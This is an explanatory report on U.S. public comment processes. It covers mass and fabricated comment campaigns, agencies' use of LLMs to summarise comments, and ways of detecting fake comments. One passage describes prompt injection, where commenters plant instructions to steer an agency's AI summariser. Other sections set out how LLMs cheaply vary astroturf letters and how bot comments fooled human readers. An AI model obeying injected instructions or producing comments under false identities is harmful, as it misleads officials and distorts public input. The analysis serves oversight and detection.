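The act does not explicitly require agencies to reply to comments. That duty developed mostly in the lower courts, according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Courts now require an agency to show that it considered and answered any comment raising a significant issue, as explained in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

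A court can block a rule if the agency fails to address a serious objection, even one that few people raised. In 2022 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a single plan to cut the ozone pollution that drifts out of 23 states. It chose the controls by estimating the point where further spending across those states would do little more to improve air quality. State agencies and industry groups warned that this point might shift if some states dropped out. In the final rule, the EPA said the plan would still apply to the remaining states, but didn't explain why the same controls would make sense for them.

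Court orders then removed 12 states from the plan. Those states accounted for over 70% of the emissions it had targeted. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to put the plan on hold for the challengers while their case continued. The majority held that the challengers would probably win because the EPA had not given a reasoned response to the warning.

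EPA lawyers look for signs that a commenter may sue and check that the draft replies are well reasoned, according to the Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted*.

This system favours people who can make technical arguments. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) argue that judges generally hold agencies accountable for ignoring technical evidence or competing interests, but not for ignoring residents' stories about their own community. Their earlier study of five energy and environmental proposals found that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while well-funded groups sent enormous submissions that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

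LLMs could narrow that gap, much as Objector helps residents find grounds for a planning objection. Spangher and colleagues found that the models' comments focused on procedure and cost, which are closer to the points courts make agencies answer. But someone trying to delay a rule could use an LLM to produce hundreds of plausible technical objections, and staff would have to check each one before dismissing it.

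### Should numbers count?

Ten thousand copies of a letter contain no more evidence about a rule's effects than one copy. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took this view in answering several campaigns. The bureau said that a rough tally might show public interest in a topic, but that it must decide "on the facts and the law" in the record.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the number of comments should matter at all. The Administrative Conference left the question open in 2021, and three of its senior fellows published their views. Richard Pierce argued that comments that only state support or opposition have no value to an agency, and that counting them isn't a reliable way to measure public opinion. Randolph May largely agreed, but pointed out that the groups behind some 22 million form comments on net neutrality must have assumed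 that the totals would matter.

Nina Mendelson also rejects treating rulemaking as a vote, but she notes that the law provides for "views" as well as data. Officials writing rules on accessible toilets need to know how much a nearby toilet matters to the dignity of wheelchair users, though public affection for an animal has no direct bearing on whether it is endangered. Mendelson cites the Coast Guard's plan in the early 2000s for live-fire weapons practice on the Great Lakes. The Coast Guard considered the plan justified and low-risk but eventually abandoned it. Mendelson thinks it would have discovered the public's resistance earlier if it had seriously asked for comments.

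Mendelson's reading fits the words of the law better, but it makes fabricated comments more harmful. She suggests that officials treat a large number of comments as a warning and investigate, for example by contacting the communities concerned. A fabricated campaign could lead them to investigate a concern that nobody has. On Pierce's view, the number of comments would mislead no one, but officials could still be misled by a commenter who falsely claims to live beside a pipeline.

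### What mass comment campaigns achieve

The EPA attracts so many campaigns that much of the research covers it alone. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, Potter examined 359 rules the agency proposed between 2007 and 2014 and found that campaigns targeted 57 of them, or 16%. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and their campaigns were more than twice as large on average.

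In 57% of the campaigns, the letters supported the EPA's position and asked it to finalize the rule as proposed. If the agency then did so, the sponsors got what they wanted, but they might have got it without the letters. Potter concluded that the data couldn't show whether campaigns affected policy.

Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in the flood?*, compared campaigns with other comments. They studied 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules and checked whether the agency mentioned them in its replies and whether the final rules changed as the letters had asked. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) gives figures from an earlier version of the research, covering 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and organisations:

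| | Campaigns | Comments from companies and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA referred to each | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The match between a commenter's requests and the final rule covers five features: who must comply, which substances are covered, what results are required, the deadlines, and the monitoring. A better match doesn't prove that company letters were more persuasive, because companies often asked for later deadlines, which may be easier to grant than the stricter limits that most environmental campaigns wanted. In the published study, the final rules generally didn't match what commenters had requested, especially when the requests came from campaigns.

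Judge-Lord objects to comparing form letters with technical comments, because the same organisations often send both. For example, 15 environmental groups generated about 944,000 comments on a 2014 proposal about which waters the Clean Water Act protects. One of the groups also sent a 69-page technical comment on behalf of several others. The EPA might cite only the technical comment but take it more seriously because of the letters.

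Judge-Lord measured the success of whole coalitions. The sample consisted of 31 rules that drew campaigns and 45 on which the same organisations commented without a campaign. Researchers scored how far each final rule moved towards what a coalition had requested, from −2 (the opposite) to 2 (most of what it wanted). The 15 environmental groups scored 1, as did a coalition of three groups that commented on an EPA air pollution rule without form letters.

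The full results offer little evidence that campaigns help. Public interest coalitions with a campaign scored about 1 point lower than those without, after adjusting for the coalition's size, the agency, the president and whether the coalition supported the rule. Private interest coalitions with a campaign scored about 0.4 points higher, but there were only 11 of them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

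Public interest groups probably run campaigns when they expect to lose, which is a more likely explanation than public support making officials less willing to agree. Supporting the proposed rule made a difference of about 1.5 points, more than any other factor, and groups that oppose a proposal have the most reason to mobilise the public. The research could also miss campaigns' influence on earlier decisions, because officials who expect a campaign may write a milder draft.

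The two approaches make different comparisons, but neither shows that form letters change rules directly. The letters may instead influence rules through Congress. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed its Do Not Call rule on telemarketing, thousands of people wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that this "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry had expected to kill the rule. Potter describes an EPA official telling a House committee that more than 800,000 comments supported a 2011 clean air rule. About two-thirds of those comments had come through campaigns.

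The statistical evidence for this route is weaker than the stories. Judge-Lord's abstract reports that coalitions did better when more legislators supported them. But in the regression, each extra legislator is associated with a rise of only 0.008 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Agencies do change rules in response to comments. On rules with large economic effects, *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, more often than requests to change the policy. A fabricated campaign of form letters is therefore unlikely to get a federal rule rewritten through numbers alone, though it could give officials political cover for something they already wanted to do.

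### Boards that can count messages

Elected school boards, and appointed boards such as the one that regulates air quality in Southern California, usually decide by a public vote. On most policy questions, members don't have to answer each argument in writing, and courts seldom overturn a vote because members ignored an argument. A school board member can oppose closing a school because 900 people emailed against it and 40 in favour, while a federal official who gave that as the only reason for a rule would risk a lawsuit.

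Elected board members have good reason to count messages, because they represent the people who write to them and may lose the next election if they ignore angry parents. But counting favors whoever can send the most emails. A thousand fabricated letters could convince a board member that most of the district opposes a plan, though they might add only one paragraph to a federal agency's replies.

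School boards have fewer people than federal agencies to check the comments they receive. The EPA has lawyers, specialists and sorting software, while a small school district may have a superintendent and an assistant. Boards often vote soon after the last speaker, leaving no time to find out who sent the emailed comments.

The difference isn't absolute. Many local decisions on individual building permits require written findings, and the political appointees who run federal agencies also care about public opinion.

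### Sorting by software

Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation, recalled at a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the clippings into categories (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, 2026). Software now does much of the sorting.

Agencies first remove duplicate comments. The EPA finds them with a program similar to a plagiarism checker, then posts one copy of each form letter and records how many people sent it. According to Potter, about 90% of the more than one million comments on the 2014 waters proposal were identical letters from campaigns, so grouping them saved a lot of reading.

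Such programs look for shared strings of words. For research, Judge-Lord removed any ten-word phrase that appeared in the proposed rule, then found comments that shared another ten-word phrase with at least 99 other comments. This works well on form letters, because people seldom write the same ten words in a row by chance.

A program that compares only wording won't match letters that make the same request in different words. One resident might write "Please keep trucks off Mill Road while children are walking to school", and another "Heavy vehicles shouldn't be using our street before and after classes". The two sentences have no words in common. An LLM can produce thousands of such variations, and someone would have to read each one.

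Suppose a campaign sends 20,000 letters, and each takes three minutes to read. Staff can read just one if the letters are identical, but if they all differ, reading them takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person.

Answering comments takes longer still. Cadmus' *Artificial Intelligence for Processing Public Comments* (2026) reports that an EPA proposal on PFAS (a group of long-lasting chemicals) in drinking water drew about 1,700 unique submissions, each requiring weeks of review, categorisation and response. Cadmus is a consultancy that argues for automation. If each submission had taken one person two weeks, the total would have been nearly 70 years of work, so the claim more plausibly describes how long each one spent in the process.

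A flood of comments can also hide useful ones. May, who took part in every net neutrality proceeding over about 15 years, told the Administrative Conference that the 2017 flood often made it nearly impossible to search for comments with relevant data. There is little evidence that mass comments delay rules. Judge-Lord cites a 2008 study of the question, but it had only nine observations.

Software that groups comments by meaning can catch reworded letters, but it may lose details. Suppose one letter about Mill Road also mentions that a culvert under the road is collapsing. If the software uses broad groups, it will put that letter with thousands of others about trucks, and a summary of the group may leave out the culvert. Narrower groups would make this less likely, but staff would have to read many more of them. The Administrative Conference recommends tools that help staff find the unique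 content in comments. These could help staff find the culvert comment if they used them before relying on the summary.

### LLMs as readers

Several federal agencies have used or tested LLMs and other generative AI on comments:

- The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse them, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.
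- The EPA has said that it may use AI to help read and answer comments, as Chemnick (2025), in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal*, reports. One of its regional offices has piloted AI summaries and draft replies, according to the National Law Review.
- HHS's *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* describes a system at the Department of Health and Human Services that tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent, and drafted summaries. The department has since retired it.

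Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says that a planned tool called SweetREX could analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with each agency deciding how much human oversight to require.

Parker, Miracle and colleagues at a US national laboratory asked LLMs to pick out the substantive passages in letters about environmental reviews and sort them by subject (*Testing Artificial Intelligence Tools to Streamline the Public Comment-Review Process for NEPA*, 2024). Several models closely matched human sorting on one short letter. On another document, every available model failed, returning contact details and email headers instead of the writer's arguments.

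The researchers also trained a model to identify sentences that contained a real comment. It correctly classified 91% of the sentences that did, but only 17% of those that didn't. These figures imply that slightly over half of the sentences contained real comments. Labelling every sentence a comment would have produced about the same F1 score, a standard measure that accounts for both missed comments and false alarms.

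Current models would almost certainly do much better. But a missed argument is hard to notice in a fluent summary, and staff may find it only by reading the original letter. An agency could estimate how often a model misses arguments by adding a few known points to a copy of a docket and checking whether they appear in the summary.

Commenters could also try to steer the software by writing instructions to it in their comments. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because LLMs sometimes treat text inside a document as an instruction. Ordinary letters can skew a summary too. If thousands of them discuss cost in different words, a model may give more space to cost and less to safety, even though the extra letters add no evidence.

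Officials could bias an AI review of comments through the instructions they give it. In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT to decide, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights policy lawyer, raised a hypothetical risk to the panel covered by Government Executive, saying that officials could just as easily have told ChatGPT to ignore every comment mentioning race.

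An agency that relies on an LLM must still persuade a court that it considered the significant points in the comments. The agency may breach its duties if it rubber-stamps the model's output, an argument that Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* describes as reasonable but untested.

A challenger would first need to know that the agency had used AI. The advocacy group Governing for Impact explains in the Yale Journal on Regulation that it tried to find out by sending a comment. It asked the Office of Personnel Management whether and how the office had used AI on a proposed rule about federal jobs, which product it had chosen and how it had bought the product.

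## How fabricated comment campaigns are made

An agency can read every comment carefully and still be wrong about who sent them. A campaign can be fake, astroturf or AI-generated without being either of the other two, but news coverage of suspicious campaigns often treats the three as the same thing.

### Identity, sponsorship and wording

A fabricated comment is one sent under a false identity, meaning that its named sender is invented or never consented, regardless of who wrote the words. A campaign has a hidden sponsor if the people who organised or paid for it keep their part secret, even if all its senders are real and mean what they say. Text is machine-written if software composed it, as when a resident uses the software Objector to write a letter to her council and signs it herself.

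False identities do the most harm, because officials count supporters or opponents who may not exist. A hidden sponsor can lead officials to mistake a paid campaign for spontaneous public feeling and overestimate how much people care. Machine-written text alone mainly misleads them about how much effort the sender made.

The table applies these distinctions to five American cases. The net neutrality docket has two rows because two unrelated campaigns produced most of its fake comments.

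| Case | False identity | Hidden sponsor | Machine-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, industry campaign (2017) | Yes, over 8.5 million comments | Yes | No LLM |
| Net neutrality, student (2017) | Yes, over 7.7 million comments | None known | No LLM |
| South Coast air district (2025) | Disputed; some named senders denied writing | Yes, client still unnamed | Disputed; the firm denies using AI |
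| Bay Area air district (2025) | Yes, at least ten letters | Yes, at first | Not established |
| North Carolina pipeline (2025) | Disputed; some named senders denied writing | Yes, at first | Not established |
| Ohio solar farm (2025–26) | Apparently, at least 34 comments | Unknown | Not established |

No one has shown that an LLM wrote the comments in any of these cases, though headlines on several of them mention AI.

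### Net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies for faster delivery. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, investigated the comments and published her findings in May 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the investigators counted over 22 million comments and found that nearly 18 million were fake:

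- More than 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign that Broadband for America, an industry group, had paid for.
- More than 7.7 million opposed repeal and came from one 19-year-old in California, a college student who used software to submit them under invented names.
- Another 1.6 million also opposed repeal. The investigators could not identify their source, but many gave mailing addresses outside the United States.

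More of the fake comments opposed repeal than supported it, but the FCC still repealed the rules. The industry group doesn't seem to have expected its comments to persuade Ajit Pai, the FCC's chairman, who already favoured repeal. Its internal documents describe the aim as giving him "volume and intellectual cover". Law&Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* quotes an email in which an industry executive and former FCC chairman wanted Pai to be able to "talk about the large number of comments supporting his position".

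Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on the campaign, but it did not make up the comments itself. Its contractors hired lead generators, firms that collect people's names and contact details and sell them to other businesses. These firms were supposed to find people who would agree to send a comment. For about 80% of the industry's comments, the plan was to put the invitation beside marketing offers, such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. Online advertisements were supposed to supply the rest.

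Nearly every lead generator made up the responses instead. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* follows one chain of contracts from Broadband for America to a political consultancy, then to a second company, and finally to a small digital advertising firm in California. The advertising firm claimed that its ads had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names from hacked records posted online in 2016. Most of the other names came from a list it had supplied a year earlier for comments on a different FCC matter.

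One comment urging repeal used the real name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

This arrangement gave the firms a reason to cheat. A lead generator with a target to meet could persuade people one at a time or copy names it already had. Copying was much cheaper, and the client received a list of names either way. Suppliers to the industry's contractors created the false identities. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs and concealed the industry's sponsorship. They found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, so they did not conclude that the companies had broken New York law.

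Six lead generators eventually settled. In 2021, three agreed to pay $4.4 million, and Insurance Journal (2023) reports that three more agreed to pay $615,000. The settlements total more than the whole campaign cost, although the firms had also worked on other campaigns. The largest, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million of the net neutrality comments.

The three firms in the first settlements had worked on more than 100 other advocacy campaigns. In the lead generators' other work, investigators found over a million fake comments on federal rules and over 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials. One firm, LCX, fabricated the responses used for about 900,000 comments to the EPA and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management in 2017 and 2018. Studies that count mass comments from those years, such as *Public Pressure*, may therefore count some comments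 that nobody agreed to send.

These campaigns predated ChatGPT, which was released in 2022, and did not need an LLM. The names came from databases or from software that invented them, and ordinary programs could submit form letters by the million.

### The South Coast heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025, after nearly two years of work, its staff proposed two rules to reduce pollution from gas furnaces and water heaters. Electric heat pumps would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' heater sales in 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would also have had to pay a fee for each gas appliance they sold, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. People could still have bought gas heaters, probably at a higher price. The district estimated that the rules would prevent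 about 2,500 early deaths.

The district's board usually receives comments from fewer than ten people on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. On June 6, 2025, the board rejected the rules seven to five and sent them back to a committee.

The emails had come through CiviClick, a company in Washington, D.C., that sells software for advocacy campaigns and calls itself "AI-powered". It had been hired by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), a leading opponent of the rules. Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who had paid for the campaign, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the newspaper's investigation.

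Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, had already described their work in a sponsored interview, Campaigns and Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. Clevinger said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region. The campaign had two rounds because staff amended the rules halfway through, and Klink said the second produced three times as many letters as the first. If the total was 20,000, about 15,000 came in the second round. Even if everyone who wrote in the first round wrote again in the second, about 3% of the people contacted would have had to respond, which is not high enough to prove fabrication.

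One email thanked the district's executive director, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several emails came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Three of the five people who answered the district's inquiries said they knew nothing about the letters in their names.

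CiviClick denies that it sent any email without consent, and Clevinger denies that it used AI in this campaign. The company offers AI tools to other clients and says it uses them to help real people personalise their messages, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a Fast Company article. The software asks a question, such as how a tax increase would affect the person's budget, and writes an email based on the answer. It also predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign.

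None of the oddities in the emails shows that AI wrote them. A misaddressed form letter could have thanked Nastri by mistake, and a platform might send messages from one address for many people who had agreed to it. Denials from people named as senders are more serious, but they concern consent and would matter just as much if a person had written every email.

### Did the emails change the vote?

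Klink said CiviClick's work "made the ultimate difference". Clevinger said they had "won by one vote", but if one member had switched, the vote would have been a 6–6 tie. Two members would have had to switch for the rules to pass 7–5. Both men made these claims in a sponsored article for people who might hire them, so they had reason to exaggerate.

The Los Angeles Times, citing people inside the agency, reported that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. This is plausible because the volume was extraordinary for the district, and most board members hold elected office elsewhere, so they have reason to care about 20,000 unhappy constituents.

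But the emails were only part of the opposition. In a statement, Klink credited a wider effort that brought in almost 40 local governments, a Democratic candidate for governor and nearly 100 business and community groups. SoCalGas and its allies encouraged mayors to testify and councils to pass resolutions. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) describes how opponents wrongly called the rules a "ban" on gas appliances. Federal prosecutor Bill Essayli warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about the cost of new appliances and wiring.

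A member who voted no could have been responding to any of these. The emails probably made a no vote easier to defend, especially for members who already had doubts, but there is no evidence that two of the seven would otherwise have voted yes. Interviews with the seven would help, particularly if they said how they had planned to vote before the emails arrived.

Showing that fabrication changed the result is even harder. The 20,000 messages may have come mostly from residents who clicked a link and agreed with the text, a real but self-selected group, or they may have been mostly fabricated and reflected almost no public opinion. The available checks covered too few people to tell which is closer to the truth.

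### Letters to Bay Area officials

The Bay Area Air District, which covers San Francisco and its surroundings, also plans to phase out gas water heaters, eventually in 2.8 million homes. In 2025 its board members received emails asking for more study of the costs before the rule took effect. Many came through Speak4, another advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI.

The emails went directly to board members rather than a public file, so outsiders could not easily examine them. According to the Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that has criticised the campaign, a watchdog called the Energy and Policy Institute obtained 85 of them through a public records request. The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten were in the names of people who had not consented. Anthony Clewis of San Pablo said of the letter in his name, "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

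Ten out of 85 is a minimum, because the reporters may not have reached everyone. It is also the strongest evidence of false identity in the recent local cases, since the people are real and reporters confirmed their denials. There is no comparable evidence that AI wrote the letters.

Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the software company that sent the comments. Chevron, the largest oil and gas producer in California, belongs to the council and gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

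That payment is probably not directly linked to the letters, because the Chronicle had reported on them by March 2026, before the second quarter began. It still shows that a company with a stake in the district's rules was supporting the sponsor while the sponsor continued to campaign. Environmental advocates also think Chevron could benefit from the council's request for more economic studies, because the request covered all of the district's future rules and Chevron owns a refinery nearby.

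In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the water heater rule by a year, after noting local objections. Eighty-five emails may have contributed, but the council was also lobbying openly, and homeowners had reason to worry about the cost of replacing a heater.

Both California cases led to calls for an official investigation. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes a letter to the state's attorney general that also went to the district attorneys of Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Clara counties. No prosecutor had opened a formal investigation of the South Coast campaign when Takemura reported on it in March 2026, and none seems to have announced one since. Unlike New York's investigators, reporters and agencies could not demand contracts and mailing records, so they have had to rely on people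 answering their questions.

### Pipeline emails in North Carolina

The clearest evidence that a campaign affected officials comes from Forsyth County, North Carolina, where the campaign seems to have hurt its own side. In 2025 the energy company Williams wanted to add 24 miles of pipe to its Transco natural gas pipeline in the area. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission decides whether to approve such projects, so the county commissioners could not approve or block this one. But supporters and opponents of pipelines both seek resolutions from local boards to present to the federal commission as evidence of what residents think.

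Emails supporting the pipeline began arriving in early July. Soraghan (2025), in *How mass emails eroded support for a North Carolina pipeline*, gives one commissioner's estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 near-identical messages, some sent at three in the morning. One came from the address "sexdemon@mocospace.com". When two commissioners replied to some of the senders, those who answered said they had not sent the emails and knew nothing about them.

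Williams gave two different explanations. A company spokesperson said residents had sent the messages themselves through a web page, where they could check the text first, and that some might have forgotten sending them. Mike Atchie, who handles community relations for the company, told the commissioners that Williams had asked unnamed groups to contact them. He said the senders had opted in, but "on a holistic basis of energy infrastructure". CiviClick, which delivered these emails too, said an unnamed third party had used its platform on Williams's behalf, and Clevinger described CiviClick as "a conduit".

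According to Atchie, a resident might have ticked a box supporting reliable energy and later found her name on a letter about a pipeline she had never heard of. She is a real person and gave some kind of permission, but she did not agree to that comment, so it counts as fabricated under this report's definition. Whether a court would agree might depend on exactly what she ticked.

In late August the board's four Republicans and three Democrats voted unanimously to ask federal officials to deny the permit unless Williams resolved the board's safety and environmental concerns. Dan Besse, one of the Democrats, had been unsure of getting even four votes. The board's Republican chairman, Don Martin, said the emails "made people mad" and led members to doubt what else the company was telling them, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement.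 It backfired* (2025).

The commissioners also had reasons unrelated to the emails, including the risk of putting a new pipe beside three existing ones. Neighbouring Guilford County had unanimously passed a milder resolution in June. Still, two commissioners from opposing parties said publicly that the campaign had damaged the company's credibility, which is better evidence of influence than a consultant's claim of success.

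CiviClick advertises an AI message generator and claims that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag its emails as form letters. Commissioners noticed almost immediately how similar the Forsyth emails were, so the campaign either did not use the tool or got little benefit from it.

### Comments on an Ohio solar farm

In Morrow County, Ohio, the evidence points to false identities but not to a sponsor. Open Road Renewables wanted to build Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm, and needed a permit from the Ohio Power Siting Board, which must decide whether a project serves the public interest.

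Doug Herling, a vice president of the company developing an Ohio solar farm, found at least 34 public comments whose senders seemed to have given false names or lied about living in the county. All 34 opposed the project. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) describes how its reporter looked up the names in voter records and an online directory. She could match only one name to the town given, and an email to that person bounced. Some real residents appear in neither source, so the failed searches don't prove that every name was invented, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them would be missing by chance.

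Herling also removed anonymous and duplicate comments and counted the rest. More than 78% supported the solar farm. Support was above 58% among commenters from the county, but only 44% among those from the three townships where the panels would go. The suspicious comments made opposition look stronger than it was, but some opposition existed without them. Herling had an interest in the result, and people who comment are a poor sample of their neighbours even when every name is real.

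In March 2026 the board refused the permit. Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged concerns about doubtful comments but said there was substantial public opposition without them. It relied heavily on the positions of the local governments, all of which opposed the project by then. Cardington Township had been neutral until December, when a trustee changed his mind and the township voted two to one against the project. The board's staff, who had recommended finding the project in the public interest, then reversed their position.

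There is no evidence that fabricated comments persuaded the trustee, who said that the staff's favourable report "did not set well with him". His vote mattered far more than 34 comments to the board, so anyone trying to stop the project would have gained more by influencing him than by submitting more comments.

The board later denied a rehearing, according to the Scioto Post. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (Kowalski, 2026) reported in August that Ohio regulators had done little about the wider problem. Nobody has publicly identified the senders, who could be an organised campaign or a few angry residents using made-up names.

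### What AI makes cheaper

Broadband for America paid about 49 cents for each fabricated comment in 2017. It was paying for a campaign that was supposed to find real supporters, so fabrication alone would cost less. The student's 7.7 million comments probably cost far less each, since he had no recruits or contractors to pay.

AI saves money mainly when every letter has to be different, because identical letters were already almost free to copy. If a writer paid $20 an hour takes ten minutes per letter, 20,000 different 200-word letters would cost about $67,000 to write. An LLM priced at $10 per million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) would produce the same amount of text for a little over $50. If the rest of the campaign costs 49 cents a letter, as in 2017, the total falls from about $77,000 to about $10,000, which is hardly more than a campaign of identical letters would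 cost.

In May 2021, soon after the New York report, Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had detected the 2017 fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI would make it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. The advocacy industry now openly sells ways to vary messages. Futurism notes, for example, that CiviClick advertises "auto-randomizing" messages and unlimited subject lines.

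The saving matters less in a small campaign. One person could have written 85 different letters to the Bay Area board in about 14 hours, or Ohio's 34 comments in an afternoon, so school boards and county commissions that can be swayed by a few dozen emails were vulnerable before LLMs existed. LLMs probably change the most for campaigns of several thousand letters, which used to be too big to write individually and too small to justify a staff of writers.

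Varied letters can also help hide a sponsor, even when no identities are false. When thousands of residents send the same letter, officials can see that someone organised the campaign, even if they don't know who. If an LLM turns each resident's brief answers into a different letter, the residents can seem to have decided independently to write. Officials would then overestimate how much of the interest was spontaneous, even if every sender had consented.

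A convincing local campaign also needs the names of people who live in the right place, which AI doesn't provide. Lead generators and advocacy platforms remain useful because they have lists of such people. An LLM can invent a resident of Cardington but can't add her to the voter roll. If a campaign uses a real resident's name without permission, she may tell an official that she didn't write the letter, however good it is, as happened in Forsyth County.

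AI also doesn't give anyone a reason to run the campaign. Most of these cases involved a company or industry with money at stake, and in several the sponsor worked through contractors. Lower costs could bring in smaller sponsors, such as a single developer or a neighbourhood group, and the case of the 2017 student shows that one determined person may not need a sponsor.

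## Telling fabricated comments from real ones

An official who suspects that a campaign is fake can study the wording of the comments, look at how they arrived, or ask the named senders. Researchers have mostly studied the wording, which is the easiest to test but can't show whether the named sender agreed to the comment.

### Human readers

In October 2019 the federal government was taking comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Max Weiss describes a program he built that submitted 1,001 machine-written comments over four days, 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the docket. The text came from GPT-2, an early LLM that Weiss had trained on comments about similar plans in other states. He withdrew all 1,001 as soon as the comment period ended.

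Weiss then mixed his machine-generated comments with real ones and paid people online to tell them apart. The 108 who had passed a screening test on obvious examples were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. They labelled 69% of the machine-generated comments human, and 67% of the real ones. Some real comments looked suspicious because of typos, or because the sender had left "Insert Comment Here" in a template.

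These readers spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment and probably knew little about Medicaid, so agency staff might have done better. Weiss had also thrown out about half of the comments he looked over, keeping those that made sense. Comments from today's models would need much less sorting.

In 2020, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would reply less often to emails written by AI than to emails written by people. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the experiment. Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on six issues, and GPT-3 wrote similar ones. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators. Legislators answered the AI's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than the students'. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy,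 but the AI's were about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

A reply is weak evidence that a legislator believed an email was real, since some offices answer nearly every email. Legislators caught some mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father.

Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with current models. The closest evidence suggests that readers rate AI-assisted text more highly. In *Whose voice counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) had people draft public comments with and without an LLM. The LLM made writing easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with it were rated higher in quality, although the writers understood the policy no better. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) similarly reports that raters found petitions better written and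 more persuasive after the platform added an AI writing tool.

Expert readers can do much better than Weiss's readers did. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites 2025 evaluations in which Pangram, a leading commercial detector, matched expert human readers. Few school districts have an expert reader on staff, and one person would need months to read a docket of 20,000 letters.

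The content of a comment might be a better clue to who wrote it than its style. When Spangher and colleagues had GPT-5 mini comment on proposed rules, fewer than 1% of its claims drew on personal experience, compared with about 6% of people's claims. But since about 94% of people's claims didn't draw on it either, its absence is almost no help in telling who wrote a single comment. Its presence isn't much better, because AI can invent it. One of Weiss's GPT-2 comments came from an imaginary Idaho social worker with over 35 years' experience.

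### Matching text

The programs that agencies use to group duplicates can score how alike two comments are by the short phrases they share. If two comments each have 100 phrases and share 80, they contain 120 different phrases in total, so their similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%.

Checking every pair in a docket of a million comments would take about 500 billion comparisons. Spangher and colleagues used a faster method called MinHash, which reduces each comment to a short list of numbers. The chance that two comments have the same number in a given position equals their similarity, so the program can estimate how alike they are by comparing only their lists.

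The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) describes an agency that used a deduplication tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Duplicates also made the 2017 net neutrality campaigns easy to spot. According to Brookings, only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38%.

One of the 2017 campaigns varied its wording by swapping synonyms. A sentence with eight interchangeable parts and three options for each has 3⁸, or 6,561, versions. Weiss notes that researchers still identified these comments afterwards, because every version followed the same template. Letters that an LLM writes separately need not share a template, so phrase matching can miss them.

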